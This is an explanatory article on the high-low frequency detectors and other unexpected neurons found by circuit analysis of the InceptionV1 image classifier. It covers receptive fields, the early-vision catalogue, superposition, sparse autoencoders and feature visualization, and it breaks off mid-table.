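# High-low frequency detectors and other unanticipated features found by circuit analysis of InceptionV1

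## The network, spatial frequency and the question at issue

High-low frequency detectors are neurons in image-classifying neural networks that fire when one side of a small patch of an image has fine texture and the other side is smooth or blurred. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI found them while examining the individual neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the detectors in a few paragraphs, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) is a full article about them. Both groups wrote that they had not anticipated such a neuron. Olah and colleagues also suggested that people had "perhaps" learned something about vision from it.

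### How a convolutional layer works

The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. A convolutional layer has a set of much smaller grids of numbers, called weights, which are learned in training. The layer places one of these grids over a patch of the image, multiplies each value in the patch by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products along with a constant. It repeats this across the whole image, shifting the grid by a pixel or two each time. A large sum means that the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. For example, if the weights are positive on the left and negative on the right, the sum is large wherever a bright area lies to the left of a dark one, so the grid detects vertical edges.

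The layer passes positive sums on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without this step, called the rectified linear unit or ReLU, a stack of convolutional layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing. ReLU also lets a neuron output zero most of the time. Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, tracked one neuron across the training images and found that its sum averaged about −200 and was positive in only 11% of cases.

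In this literature, a neuron is one such grid of weights together with its outputs at every position. Since the weights stay the same as the grid moves, a neuron that detects vertical edges detects them anywhere in the picture. The next layer computes the same kind of sum, but its inputs are the outputs of earlier neurons instead of red, green and blue values. An edge detector in one layer can thus be an input to a corner detector in the next.

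### InceptionV1 and its first five layers

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu et al., 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a network designed for a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs from the ImageNet database into 1,000 categories. The network has 22 layers of weights, takes in pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and was trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. When the predictions of several copies were combined, the correct label was missing from the top five for 6.67% of the test pictures, the best result that year. A single copy, given one crop of each picture, had an error rate of 10.07% by the same measure.

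Other classifiers overtook InceptionV1 long ago, but it remains useful to people who study the insides of networks because it has only roughly 10,000 neurons, few enough for a small group to go through by hand. Training adjusted the weights to get the final category right. Nobody specified what any neuron should detect or supplied labels for edges, curves or texture. The detectors in the early layers are there because they helped, directly or indirectly, to distinguish a thousand categories.

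The high-low frequency detectors sit in the fourth layer. The first five layers look like this:

| Layer | What it does | Neurons | Widest receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 grids, moving two pixels at a time | 64 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 grids, which recombine earlier neurons at a single position | 64 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 grids | 192 | 19 |
| mixed3a | grids of several sizes side by side | 256 | 59 |
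| mixed3b | grids of several sizes side by side | 480 | 91 |

The receptive field in the last column is the region of the original image that can affect a neuron's output at one position. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived a formula for its width. The width is one pixel plus (k − 1) × S for every layer up to and including the neuron's own, where k is the width of the layer's grid and S is the product of the strides, or step sizes, of all the layers before it. For conv2d0 this gives 1 + 6 × 1 = 7. The next layer is a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each 3×3 window. Because conv2d0 moves two pixels at a time, pooling adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels and brings the width to 11. Pooling also has a stride of two, so one step in conv2d2 corresponds to four pixels of the image. After a second round of pooling, one step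 in mixed3a corresponds to eight, so the field widens quickly from there.

The high-low frequency detectors belong to the part of mixed3a that uses 3×3 grids. By the same arithmetic, their field is 43 pixels wide, about a fifth of the picture's width, which leaves about twenty pixels for the texture on each side. A neuron in conv2d0 has a field only seven pixels wide, too small for comparing two textures. Even 43 pixels is an upper limit, because pixels near the centre have more paths through the layers to the neuron and so, as Araujo and colleagues point out, carry more weight than those at the edge.

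### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness or colour alternates across an image. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels have ten times the spatial frequency of stripes that repeat every 40. One can write any photograph, even one without stripes, as a sum of wave patterns of many frequencies and orientations, and then ask which frequencies are strong in which part of it. Low frequencies carry the coarse layout of a scene and high frequencies its fine detail (Kauffmann, Ramanoël and Peyrin, 2014, *The neural bases of spatial frequency processing during scene perception*). Blurring a picture removes mostly the high frequencies, so a blurred face is still recognisably a face, but its eyelashes are no longer visible.

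In a photograph of a bird against the sky, with the lens focused on the bird, the barbs of its feathers alternate between light and dark every few pixels, while the sky hardly changes. The bird's outline is therefore a boundary between high and low spatial frequency. It need not also be a boundary between dark and light. If a grey bird is set against an equally grey sky, the average brightness is the same on both sides, and a neuron that only subtracted one side's brightness from the other's would not respond, although the difference in texture is obvious.

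A printed page with a wide margin also has high frequency next to low, because the lines of text alternate rapidly between black and white while the margin is blank. But nothing is out of focus, and no object ends where the text does, because text and margin are on one sheet of paper. A change in frequency is therefore a fallible clue to the edge of an object. Schubert and colleagues found both kinds of case among the real photographs that made the neurons fire: the tiny head feathers of a hummingbird and the lettering of a watermark.

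### The Circuits project and its vocabulary

The detectors were discovered during the Circuits project, which grew out of work by Christopher Olah at OpenAI. In 2018 Olah began trying to explain what individual neurons do from the weights that feed into them. Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata extended the work to more neurons and larger groups of them. Olah was the first to notice the high-low frequency detectors, and Ludwig Schubert then analysed them in detail. Chelsea Voss was a co-author of the article.

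The group published in Distill, an online machine-learning journal, as a "thread" of short articles, most of them on one family of neurons or one technique, with room for comment by outsiders. *Zoom In* opened the thread on 10 March 2020, and the article on high-low frequency detectors followed on 27 January 2021. Discussion took place in an open Slack channel. In the slides for a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah counted more than 300 members but only about 20 active participants. The channel had more than 600 members by the time of *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021). Few people were actually analysing neurons, which matters when the evidence that a feature was unanticipated is that it surprised those people.

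*Zoom In* reports findings and also argues that researchers should study a network the way biologists study an organism, part by part. Olah and colleagues made three claims, all of which they labelled speculative: that networks consist of understandable features, that the connections between features are also understandable, and that similar features and connections form in different networks. They followed the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about living cells in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. They thought strong claims were worth stating despite that risk.

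In this work, a *feature* is a quantity computed from the input, in practice the output of one neuron or of a weighted combination of neurons in the same layer. Olah and colleagues call a feature *meaningful* if it genuinely responds to a property of the image that people can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear, even if the response is noisy. A *family* is a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, typically one pattern in a range of orientations.

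A *circuit* is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In a convolutional network, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. If the upper-left weight is positive, activity of the earlier neuron in that position raises the later neuron's sum, and if the weight is negative, the activity lowers the sum. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron deeper in InceptionV1 with positive weights for windows near the top of its field and for wheels near the bottom. One can fairly guess from those weights alone that the neuron detects cars.

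Some neurons are harder to interpret. One in a late layer fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found no property that the three share. They called such neurons polysemantic and regarded them as a major obstacle to the programme. Researchers now have better tools for this problem. Gorton (2024) re-examined the same five layers with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity using only a few features at a time from a long learned list.

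### A neuron one might guess, and one the researchers did not

The curve detector is the natural comparison for the high-low frequency detector. InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors in mixed3b. Each fires for curved lines and outlines in one range of orientations, preferring a radius of around 60 pixels, and its firing gradually weakens as the curve rotates out of that range. Together they cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues call this "the kind of feature one might guess exists" before looking, and there are three reasons one might. Cammarata and colleagues describe curve detection as a modest step up from edge detection, which nearly everyone agrees networks learn. Neuroscientists had already found cells that respond to curves in the visual cortex of animals. And a network that must recognise wheels, eyes and cups has an obvious use for curves.

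The high-low frequency detectors are a family of fifteen neurons in mixed3a, one layer earlier. One fires when the left of its field has fine texture and the right is smooth, another fires when the sides are swapped, and others fire when the division is horizontal or slanted. Together they too cover every direction. Schubert and colleagues wrote that they would not have expected to find such a feature. Olah and colleagues report that the neurons confused them at first, but that the explanation they found seemed "simple and elegant". They explain the neurons' use by noting that a jump from fine texture to blur often marks where an object in focus ends and the background begins.

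Training produced high-low frequency detectors and curve detectors in the same way and from the same labels. Neither was a training target, and Cammarata and colleagues remark on how surprising it is that a network trained only to name objects contains curve detectors. The difference is that researchers had curve detectors in mind beforehand, but not high-low frequency detectors.

Schubert and colleagues drew a modest conclusion about their methods from this. They had worried that the methods might work only on features that people find intuitive, and the detectors were one unintuitive feature that the methods could handle. The more ambitious question is whether finding such a neuron shows that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, can reveal what a model knows. A sceptic would say that interpretability only confirms what researchers already expect. Here, InceptionV1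 "knows" that blur often marks a background if its weights encode that regularity and its classifications draw on it.

People who answer yes to that question are usually making three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that the neuron detects what it is named for. This claim is about the network, so researchers can test it by varying the texture on either side of an artificial image and recording the neuron's response, or by reading the weights. If the claim is false, the other two fail as well, because nobody can learn from a surprising feature that does not exist.

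The claim that nobody expected the neuron is about people, so experiments on InceptionV1 can't test it. The researchers who found the neuron can reliably report their own surprise, but they are much less reliable about what vision scientists or camera engineers would have said in 2019. Searching the older literature of those fields is a better test than anyone's recollection.

The claim that people learned something about vision does not follow from their surprise. The neuron that fires for cats and cars was surely unexpected, and researchers learned a good deal from it about how networks pack several features into one neuron, but they learned nothing about cats or cars. To have learned something about vision from the high-low frequency detector, people would need an idea they can use outside the network, such as a cue that psychologists can test on human observers or a kind of cell that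 neuroscientists can look for in a brain. The idea need not be new to the world, since a researcher can learn from a network something that has been in another field's textbooks for thirty years.

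## Surveys of the network's neurons and the unexpected features they turned up

Olah's group came across the high-low frequency detectors while taking an inventory of the network. In 2020 the group published a catalogue of early vision in InceptionV1, which covers all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers. The catalogue grew out of Olah's plan to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron, so the group looked at neurons it would never have thought to search for.

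### How the group sorted 1,056 neurons

The group judged each neuron by images optimized to activate it, real images that made it fire, and its weights from the previous layer and to the next one. It sorted neurons that seemed to detect variations of one thing into named families. The group wrote whole articles about curve detectors but spent only a few minutes each on many other neurons.

The group called its families ad hoc. It suspected that some were "real", but described others as categories of convenience or as ones in which it had little confidence. It published them anyway because sorting can be useful before a theory justifies it. Biologists, for example, classified species long before they had a theory of evolution.

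The first layer is the easiest to sort because most of its neurons belong to two types that researchers already knew well. Gabor filters respond to an edge or a few stripes at one angle, and colour-contrast detectors respond to one colour next to another. Together they make up 85% of the layer, according to a newsletter item on the catalogue, Dynamically Typed's *Distill*. In the second layer, some neurons add up Gabor filters that are negatives of each other, so they respond to an edge whichever side of it is dark. Neuroscientists have long known of cells in the visual cortex that do much the same.

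In the third layer, conv2d2, about a quarter of the neurons detect lines, and the first detectors for tiny curves and corners appear. A handful of neurons respond to one texture on one side of their receptive field and a different texture on the other. These are the closest neurons in the first three layers to high-low frequency detectors. By the fifth layer there are more than a dozen families of neurons, including crude detectors for very small heads.

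### Fifteen neurons in mixed3a

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that Schubert and colleagues found the detectors while "systematically characterizing" the early layers. Szegedy and colleagues gave the layer mixed3a 256 neurons. The fifteen detectors make up 5.9% of these, and nearly 12% of the 128 in the layer's 3×3 part.

That is a large share for a feature nobody was looking for. It also makes a misreading less likely, because it is easier to see a pattern that isn't there in one odd neuron than in fifteen, with the angle changing from one to the next. The researchers also listed four neurons in mixed4a, the sixth layer, that detect the same contrast on a larger scale, but did not discuss them in the catalogue.

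### Other finds in the early layers

Mixed3a also contains black-and-white detectors, neurons that fire when there is no colour. Colour detectors in earlier layers compare a colour with something close to its opposite, such as blue with yellow. From mixed3a on, many compare a colour with grey. The group examined the weights of one black-and-white detector and found that almost all the large ones were negative and came from colour neurons. In logical terms, the neuron computes NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR colour 3 ...).

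A neuron with mostly negative weights can still fire, because its sum includes a constant. Suppose the constant is 5 and every colour neuron has a weight of −1. On a grey patch the colour neurons output zero, so the sum is 5 and the detector fires. If the patch is red and one colour neuron outputs 7, the sum is −2, which ReLU turns into zero. The group suggested that the detector helps the network recognise greyscale photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others. It also pointed to a later neuron that detects black-and-white portraits. Dynamically Typed called circuits like this one "super intuitive once you think about them for a bit". The group said something similar about high-low frequency detectors after the initial confusion.

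The triangle detectors in mixed3a combine line detectors from the previous layer, including some that respond to a line shifted to one side. They do respond to triangles, but the next layer seldom seems to use them to find triangles. More often it uses them as general detectors of several edges at once, or pools them with many other neurons to detect outlines that bulge outward. The optimized images show what makes these neurons fire, but on their own would have given no reason to suspect these other uses.

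The boundary detectors in mixed3b could have misled the group in a similar way. They look like more edge or curve detectors in their optimized images and in the photographs that make them fire. But their weights show that they combine several cues to where one object ends and another begins, including changes in colour and the output of the high-low frequency detectors. They respond similarly whichever side has the colour or the fine texture. The group came to think of boundary detection as the "goal" of several earlier families, in the sense that training keeps a feature only if later layers can use it.

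Another family in mixed3b detects fur that parts, as hair does on a person's head. Each of these neurons combines simpler fur detectors from mixed3a, arranged so that their directions converge. The group thought the circuit was probably specific to ImageNet, which contains many dogs.

The last of the early finds came from a disagreement with Network Dissection, an automatic method that labels a neuron by checking its activity against a fixed list of concepts. The method's best match for neuron 372 in mixed3b was "cat", but the neuron appeared to the group to detect whiskers pointing left. The two readings are compatible, since a whisker detector would fire on many pictures of cats. The group found similar mismatches for curve and boundary detectors in the same layer, which the method matched weakly to whole objects that such an early layer could hardly recognise. The whisker reading relies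 on people looking at pictures, and the group did not report testing it with artificial whiskers.

### Dog heads and cars in the later layers

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described two more surprises from deeper in the network. About a hundred of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs. Over three layers, one set of these neurons responds to heads that face left, and a mirror-image set responds to heads that face right. Each set has negative weights to the other, so evidence for a left-facing head counts against a right-facing one. Later neurons have positive weights from both sets and fire for a dog's head facing either way.

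The weights also depend on position. The neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side. Where the two pathways merge, the positive weights extend from the centre in a different direction for each pathway, so that the snout ends up in the same place whichever way the dog faces.

Olah and colleagues were "somewhat surprised" that training had produced this, because a cruder solution was available. A neuron that responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement would also fire for heads facing either way. They noted that some connections bypass the two pathways. They had not yet tested their account by editing the weights, but planned to.

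*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) provides some outside support for the merging. Bozoukov analysed layers mixed4a to mixed4e and found features in mixed4b for animals facing left and for animals facing right. Bozoukov then removed a feature's contribution and checked which activity in the next layer changed most. Both features led to a single animal feature in mixed4c, which led in turn to features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. The support is limited because this is one worked example, and Bozoukov describes the merged feature in one place as detecting animal faces and in another as detecting animals near the bottom of the picture.

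The other surprise is that the mixed4c neuron that detects cars from their windows and wheels connects most strongly to several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. One would expect that layer to have its own car detector.

The group did not use the word "surprising" for all of these finds:

| Find | Where | The group's own description |
|---|---|---|
| High-low frequency detectors | mixed3a | "more surprising" than curve detectors |
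| Black-and-white detectors | mixed3a | "interesting" |
| Triangle detectors used for edges | mixed3a | no comment of this kind |
| Boundary detectors | mixed3b | "striking" |
| Parted-fur detectors | mixed3b | "interesting" |
| Whisker detector labelled "cat" | mixed3b | "fun" |
| Left and right dog-head pathways | several later layers | "somewhat surprised" |
| Car feature spread over dog neurons | mixed4c and the layer after | "surprising" |

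The group expressed outright surprise at three of the eight features. Two of those surprises concerned how the network organises its features, since it is common knowledge that dogs can face left or right and that cars have wheels. Only the high-low frequency detectors were surprising for the visual property itself, so they are the main evidence in any argument that people learned something about vision from this network.

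### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The dog neurons that also carry the car feature are polysemantic, like the neuron that fires for both cats and cars. The appendix to *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article by Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Schubert, had already mentioned neurons in this network's mixed4d layer that react to several unrelated concepts. Olah and colleagues explain that such neurons make circuits hard to read. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, for example, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

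The car circuit suggested an explanation for neurons that respond to both cars and dogs. Mixed4c has a neuron for cars alone, and the mixing happens after it, so the cause is not that the network failed to separate them. Olah and colleagues proposed that the network saves neurons by spreading a feature over neurons that mainly do something else, and they called this superposition.

Suppose a car raises each of 100 dog neurons by 0.1. A later neuron that takes 0.1 times the output of each gets 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If instead a dog drives a single dog neuron to 1, the later neuron gets only 0.1, which a small negative constant can cancel. The later neuron can therefore recover the car feature, although no neuron in the earlier layer is reserved for cars. The scheme fails if too many dog neurons are active at once, because ten of them at full strength also add up to 1. It therefore works best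 for features that rarely appear together, which is mostly true of cars and dogs in ImageNet. A layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes how this idea led to a new tool, the sparse autoencoder. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained very small networks on artificial data with more features than the networks had neurons. Because they had made the data, they knew what the features were, and they found that the networks did store several of them in overlapping directions. This gave researchers a reason to look for features in combinations of neurons, as sparse autoencoders do.

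Superposition can also make the catalogue incomplete, because someone who examines neurons one at a time may miss a feature that exists only as a pattern across many neurons.

### Surveying the same layers with sparse autoencoders

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, went back to the five layers of the catalogue to look for such features. The method approximates the activity of a layer at one position, written as a list of numbers *x*, by a sum:

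*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction (a fixed pattern across the neurons) and each *f* is the strength of that feature at this position. Training adjusts the directions to make the approximation close, but it also penalizes the total strength of the features, with a weight called λ. The penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero, so that a few features account for each position.

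Gorton allowed twice as many features as neurons in the first layer, four times as many in the next two and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. To save computing power, Gorton used only the 3×3 part of mixed3a and the 5×5 part of mixed3b. The 5×5 part has 96 neurons, so an eightfold expansion gives 768 features. Training used activity from ten positions in each ImageNet picture, favouring positions with strong activity because most of the others show empty background. It continued until the autoencoder had processed 5 billion samples.

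Curve detectors were the obvious test because they were the most closely studied neurons in the network. *Curve Detectors* had concluded that together they span all orientations. Gorton tested the features on artificial curves of many orientations and radii, as the earlier researchers had done with the neurons. Some features closely matched the known neurons. Others responded most to orientations in the gaps between neurons, where no single neuron responded strongly. The ten curve neurons therefore cover every orientation, but they cover some only weakly, which the first survey overlooked.

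The method also made it possible to interpret some neurons that the group had been unable to explain. The autoencoder split neuron 44 in conv2d1, which the catalogue had not placed in any family, into features for brightness changes at several angles, colour contrast and edges. It split a mixed3b neuron that responds to boundaries, most strongly those with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one for furry boundaries at the same angle.

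A third neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the catalogue had already described it as possibly polysemantic. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features but also kept a double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a mistake of the method and trained two more autoencoders with higher values of λ. As λ rose, the double-curve feature got weaker and the two single-curve features got stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the features found depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

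Gorton called the study a very early report that gives examples, not a systematic comparison. Later experiments weakened the case for training on one part of a layer at a time. When Gorton trained an autoencoder on the whole of mixed3b, many features were spread across parts, and even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 part had only about 80% of its positive weight there. The first autoencoders must therefore have missed some features. They covered the part of mixed3a that contains the high-low frequency detectors, but the detailed tests were of curves.

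### Whether the families are real

The group wondered whether its families were natural clusters or just convenient groupings made by people. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) provides some evidence. A group crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that takes the activity for one picture and predicts the activity for 32 versions of it, made from 16 rotations, each with and without a mirror flip. Each feature it learns therefore has a record of how it changes as the picture is rotated or flipped. Two features are closely related if some rotation or flip turns one record into the other.

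Gorton applied this method to mixed3b and plotted closely related features near each other. They formed distinct clusters that largely matched the families in the catalogue. The borders between families were much less clear with an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This is good evidence that the group did not simply invent its families, but weaker evidence that rotated copies are the right basis for a family, because the method assumes from the start that rotated copies are related. The high-low frequency detectors are one layer earlier, so this result does not cover them directly.

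In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) question whether the members of a family are separate features. Cammarata, who led the original work on curve detectors, is a co-author. They replaced the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with blocks of several directions and found that one block stayed active for curves of every orientation. In their account, the network has one continuous representation of curve orientation, and the neurons and Gorton's features are slices of it. They call the large number of autoencoder features an artefact of the method.

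The block had sixteen directions available, far more than a circle needs. As a curve turns through 360°, the block's activity traces a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split this loop into components that go round once, twice, three times and so on for each full turn of the curve. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. The second has the same value for a curve and for the same curve turned by 180°, which would explain why some curve-related neurons in the catalogue respond equally to both.

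If Fel and colleagues are right, it makes little sense to ask how many curve detectors the network has, and the ones Gorton found were missing only in the sense that nobody had sampled the circle of orientations at those points. The high-low frequency detectors also form a ring of orientations, so the count of fifteen may likewise reflect how the network divides one continuous feature among its neurons. They would then be one feature rather than fifteen, though that feature would be just as real and unexpected.

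### Neurons without a name

The more basic weakness of the catalogue is that a neuron can enter a family only if someone can say what it detects. Every layer has some neurons that nobody could place. The group found mixed3b especially frustrating, because many of its neurons seem to be on the way to detecting some part of an animal but still respond to much else. A survey like this tends to make a network look more understandable than it is. It may also miss the most foreign features, since neurons that detect something people have no concept for would be left uncategorised. The high-low frequency detectors were unexpected, but a short phrase was enough to describe the pattern once someone had noticed it.

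Automatic methods do not remove the bias toward noticing expected features if a person has to interpret the results. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) recorded activity in the first two layers for a million pictures and used independent component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the main ways it varied. They had listed seven properties to expect, such as the angle of an edge and the contrast between green and purple, and they found all seven in both layers. But they had taken the list from the group's catalogue, and they expected nothing in particular from the uncategorised neurons. They warned that people are more likely to notice a change they already have in mind.

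Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether neurons that researchers pick as good examples are easier to understand than others. Participants saw images that made a neuron in InceptionV1 fire strongly and images that did not, and then chose which of two new photographs would make it fire. They were right 82% of the time when the example images were optimized and 92% when they were photographs; chance was 50%. They did slightly better on hand-picked neurons than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

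This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that only a few showpiece neurons make sense to people. With ten participants, the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference. The task was also easier than naming a neuron, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the neuron's activity. Even for a polysemantic neuron, a participant could answer correctly by matching a texture, without being able to say what the neuron detects.

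The group answered the charge of cherry-picking by letting readers look at the weights. In the online catalogue, a reader can click on any neuron, named or not, and see its connections to the 50 neurons it is most strongly linked to in the layer before and the 50 in the layer after. For a neuron in mixed3a, the 50 in the layer before are about a quarter of that layer's 192 neurons. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the group showed only the connections that supported its interpretation, because a sceptic can check each of the fifteen high-low frequency detectors. It doesn't help much with the neurons that have no family, because a reader sees the same weights that the group couldn't interpret.

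## What makes the detectors fire: optimized images, photographs and artificial patterns

Before examining the weights, Schubert and colleagues used three methods to test whether the name "high-low frequency detector" fit the neurons. They optimized images to make the neurons fire, looked up the photographs that made one of the neurons fire most strongly, and drew artificial patterns with a chosen frequency on each side. All three methods indicated the same feature, which matters because each can go wrong for different reasons.

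### Images optimized to make a neuron fire

For any image, one can calculate how a small change in each pixel would change a neuron's output. Feature visualization starts from random noise, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the output, recalculates the directions for the altered image, and repeats this many times, a method called gradient ascent. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps for the images in *Feature Visualization*.

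Without precautions, the result is mostly noise and fine, meaningless patterns to which the network happens to respond strongly. To prevent this, the group randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels at each step, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5° and shifted it again, so that a pattern could build up only if it still produced a strong response after these changes. The group also adjusted the image as a sum of waves instead of pixel by pixel, which reduced the fine noise.

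Unlike photographs, optimized images separate what makes a neuron fire from what merely accompanies it. Dogs' eyes usually appear with the rest of the face in photographs, so a neuron that responds only to eyes will fire for pictures of whole faces. If an optimized image has eyes and no snout, the eyes are probably what matters. Schubert and colleagues argue that optimized images therefore establish a causal link, since every change from the initial noise is there because it made the neuron fire more. That is slightly too strong, because the precautions against noise also shape the image.

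The optimized images for the detectors all had a fine pattern on one side and a smoother one on the other. The fine side contained only greens and magentas, perhaps because some earlier neurons respond slightly to those colours. The researchers thought the other patterns that formed along the dividing line probably lay outside the region that really affects the neuron.

A single optimized image may show only one of several things that activate a neuron. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron in mixed4a that seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the other images optimized for it had no eyes, but all had a fur texture. The photographs fit this pattern too, and one showed a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

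To get different images, the group optimizes several at once and rewards them for being unlike each other. For each image it computes a table *G*, the Gram matrix, from the outputs *h* of the neurons in one layer:

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σ *h*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) × *h*ⱼ(*x*, *y*), summed over all positions (*x*, *y*)

For example, the entry for a stripe neuron and a blue neuron is large if stripes and blue often occur in the same places. The optimization then maximizes

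Σ *A*(*a*) − *w* × Σ (*G*ₐ · *G*ᵦ) / (‖*G*ₐ‖ ‖*G*ᵦ‖)

The first sum adds up the neuron's output *A*(*a*) for each image *a*. The second adds up the cosine similarity of the tables *G*ₐ and *G*ᵦ for all pairs of different images *a* and *b*. This similarity is 1 if the two tables' entries are in the same proportions and 0 if the tables have nothing in common. Two images with similar textures therefore lower the total, by an amount that depends on the weight *w*.

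Schubert and colleagues applied this to neuron 136 in mixed3a, and every image still showed the contrast between fine and smooth. This made them "reasonably confident" that no other kind of pattern activates the detectors.

The diversity term rewards new textures and colours but not new arrangements, because the Gram matrix sums over positions and does not record where anything is. Moving the fine texture from the right side to the left would hardly change the matrix, so the method could easily miss that a neuron also fires with the sides swapped. In *Diverse feature visualizations*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) found that earlier ways of making several images per neuron underestimated the variety of patterns that drive even fairly low-level neurons. Those methods used different starting images or random sampling instead of a diversity term, but the finding is still a reason not to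 treat the absence of a second pattern in a handful of images as proof that the neuron responds to only one.

When optimization goes wrong, it can produce fine repetitive patterns like those in one half of these detectors' images. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) show in *VITAL* that repetitive patterns and irrelevant features remain common in images made by standard methods, especially for newer networks. The fine pattern in the detectors' images is probably not an artefact of the method, because an artefact should appear all over the image, whereas this pattern stays on one side, and the side differs between neurons.

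The smooth half is harder to interpret. Görgün and colleagues note that optimization leaves irrelevant areas of an image mostly unchanged. If the starting noise is faint, a smooth half could mean that smoothness there makes the neuron fire, or just that nothing there affects it. Deciding between these requires looking at images that the optimizer did not make.

*VITAL* reduces artefacts by matching the statistics of real images that activate the neuron, instead of maximizing its output. People in the paper's user study found the resulting images easier to understand. But because these images are based on photographs that strongly activate the neuron, they do not provide evidence independent of those photographs for checking the neuron's name.

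### Photographs that made neuron 136 fire

Schubert and colleagues also searched the training set for the patches that activated the same neuron most strongly, taking only the strongest position in each image. Many showed a textured object in focus against a blurred background: the latticework of a microphone, the head feathers of a hummingbird, the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. The exceptions included the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, and the text of a watermark.

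The metal and the screen are parts of one object, at about the same distance from the camera, so the patch contains no boundary between an object and its background. The watermark is an even clearer case, because someone added the lettering to the finished photograph. We would expect a neuron that compares fine texture with smooth texture to fire there, but not one that detects where objects end. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the detectors are not the same as boundary detectors.

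These patches show that a change in frequency can make the neuron fire without an object boundary. To test whether it stays silent at an object boundary without a change in frequency, one would also need to record its output on pictures such as a plain white cup in front of a plain dark wall. If the neuron's name is accurate, such pictures won't appear in a collection of its strongest responses.

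The photographs suggest that the smooth half of the optimized images matters to the neuron's response. The researchers report that every top patch has both a high-frequency area and a low-frequency area. If the neuron needed only fine texture on one side, some of these patches should have fine texture throughout, as gravel or grass does.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists the usual difficulties of searching a dataset: it takes a lot of computing, the dataset may lack informative images, and it can be hard to tell which part of a picture the neuron responded to. The last problem is milder for these detectors than for neurons deep in the network, because their receptive field is at most 43 pixels wide, which leaves little room for irrelevant objects.

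A more serious limit is that the search covers few responses. Each neuron in mixed3a produces an output at 28 × 28 = 784 positions in each picture, which gives more than 900 million outputs across the about 1.2 million training pictures. The published patches come from the very highest of these outputs, and from only one of the fifteen detectors.

### Artificial patterns with a chosen angle and frequency

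With artificial images, researchers can change one property at a time and plot the neuron's output, whereas photographs differ in many ways at once. Neuroscientists call such plots tuning curves and have long used them to study cells in the visual system.

Schubert and colleagues drew images in which a fine pattern fills one half and a coarser one fills the other. They varied the angle of the whole pattern and the ratio between the two frequencies. One way to write such an image is:

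*I*(*x*, *y*) = *m* + *c* × cos(2π*fu*) × cos(2π*fv*)

where *u* = *x* cos θ + *y* sin θ and *v* = *y* cos θ − *x* sin θ

Here *I* is the brightness at each point, *m* is the average brightness and *c* is the contrast. The coordinates *u* and *v* are *x* and *y* rotated by the angle θ. The frequency *f* is *F* where *u* is positive and *F*/*r* where *u* is negative, so *r* is the ratio of the high frequency to the low one. At θ = 0° the fine pattern is on the right, and at 180° it is on the left. The group used similar crossed cosine waves to test the earlier neurons from which the detectors are built.

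Suppose a neuron with a circular field adds up the share of its right half that contains fine texture and subtracts the share of its left half that does. At 0° the sum is 1 − 0 = 1. At 45°, fine texture covers three quarters of the right half and one quarter of the left, so the sum is 0.5. At 90° the shares are equal and the sum is zero. Beyond 90° the sum is negative, and ReLU turns it into zero. The table compares this idealized neuron with two that one might confuse with it:

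| Neuron | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires for fine texture on the right and smooth on the left | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
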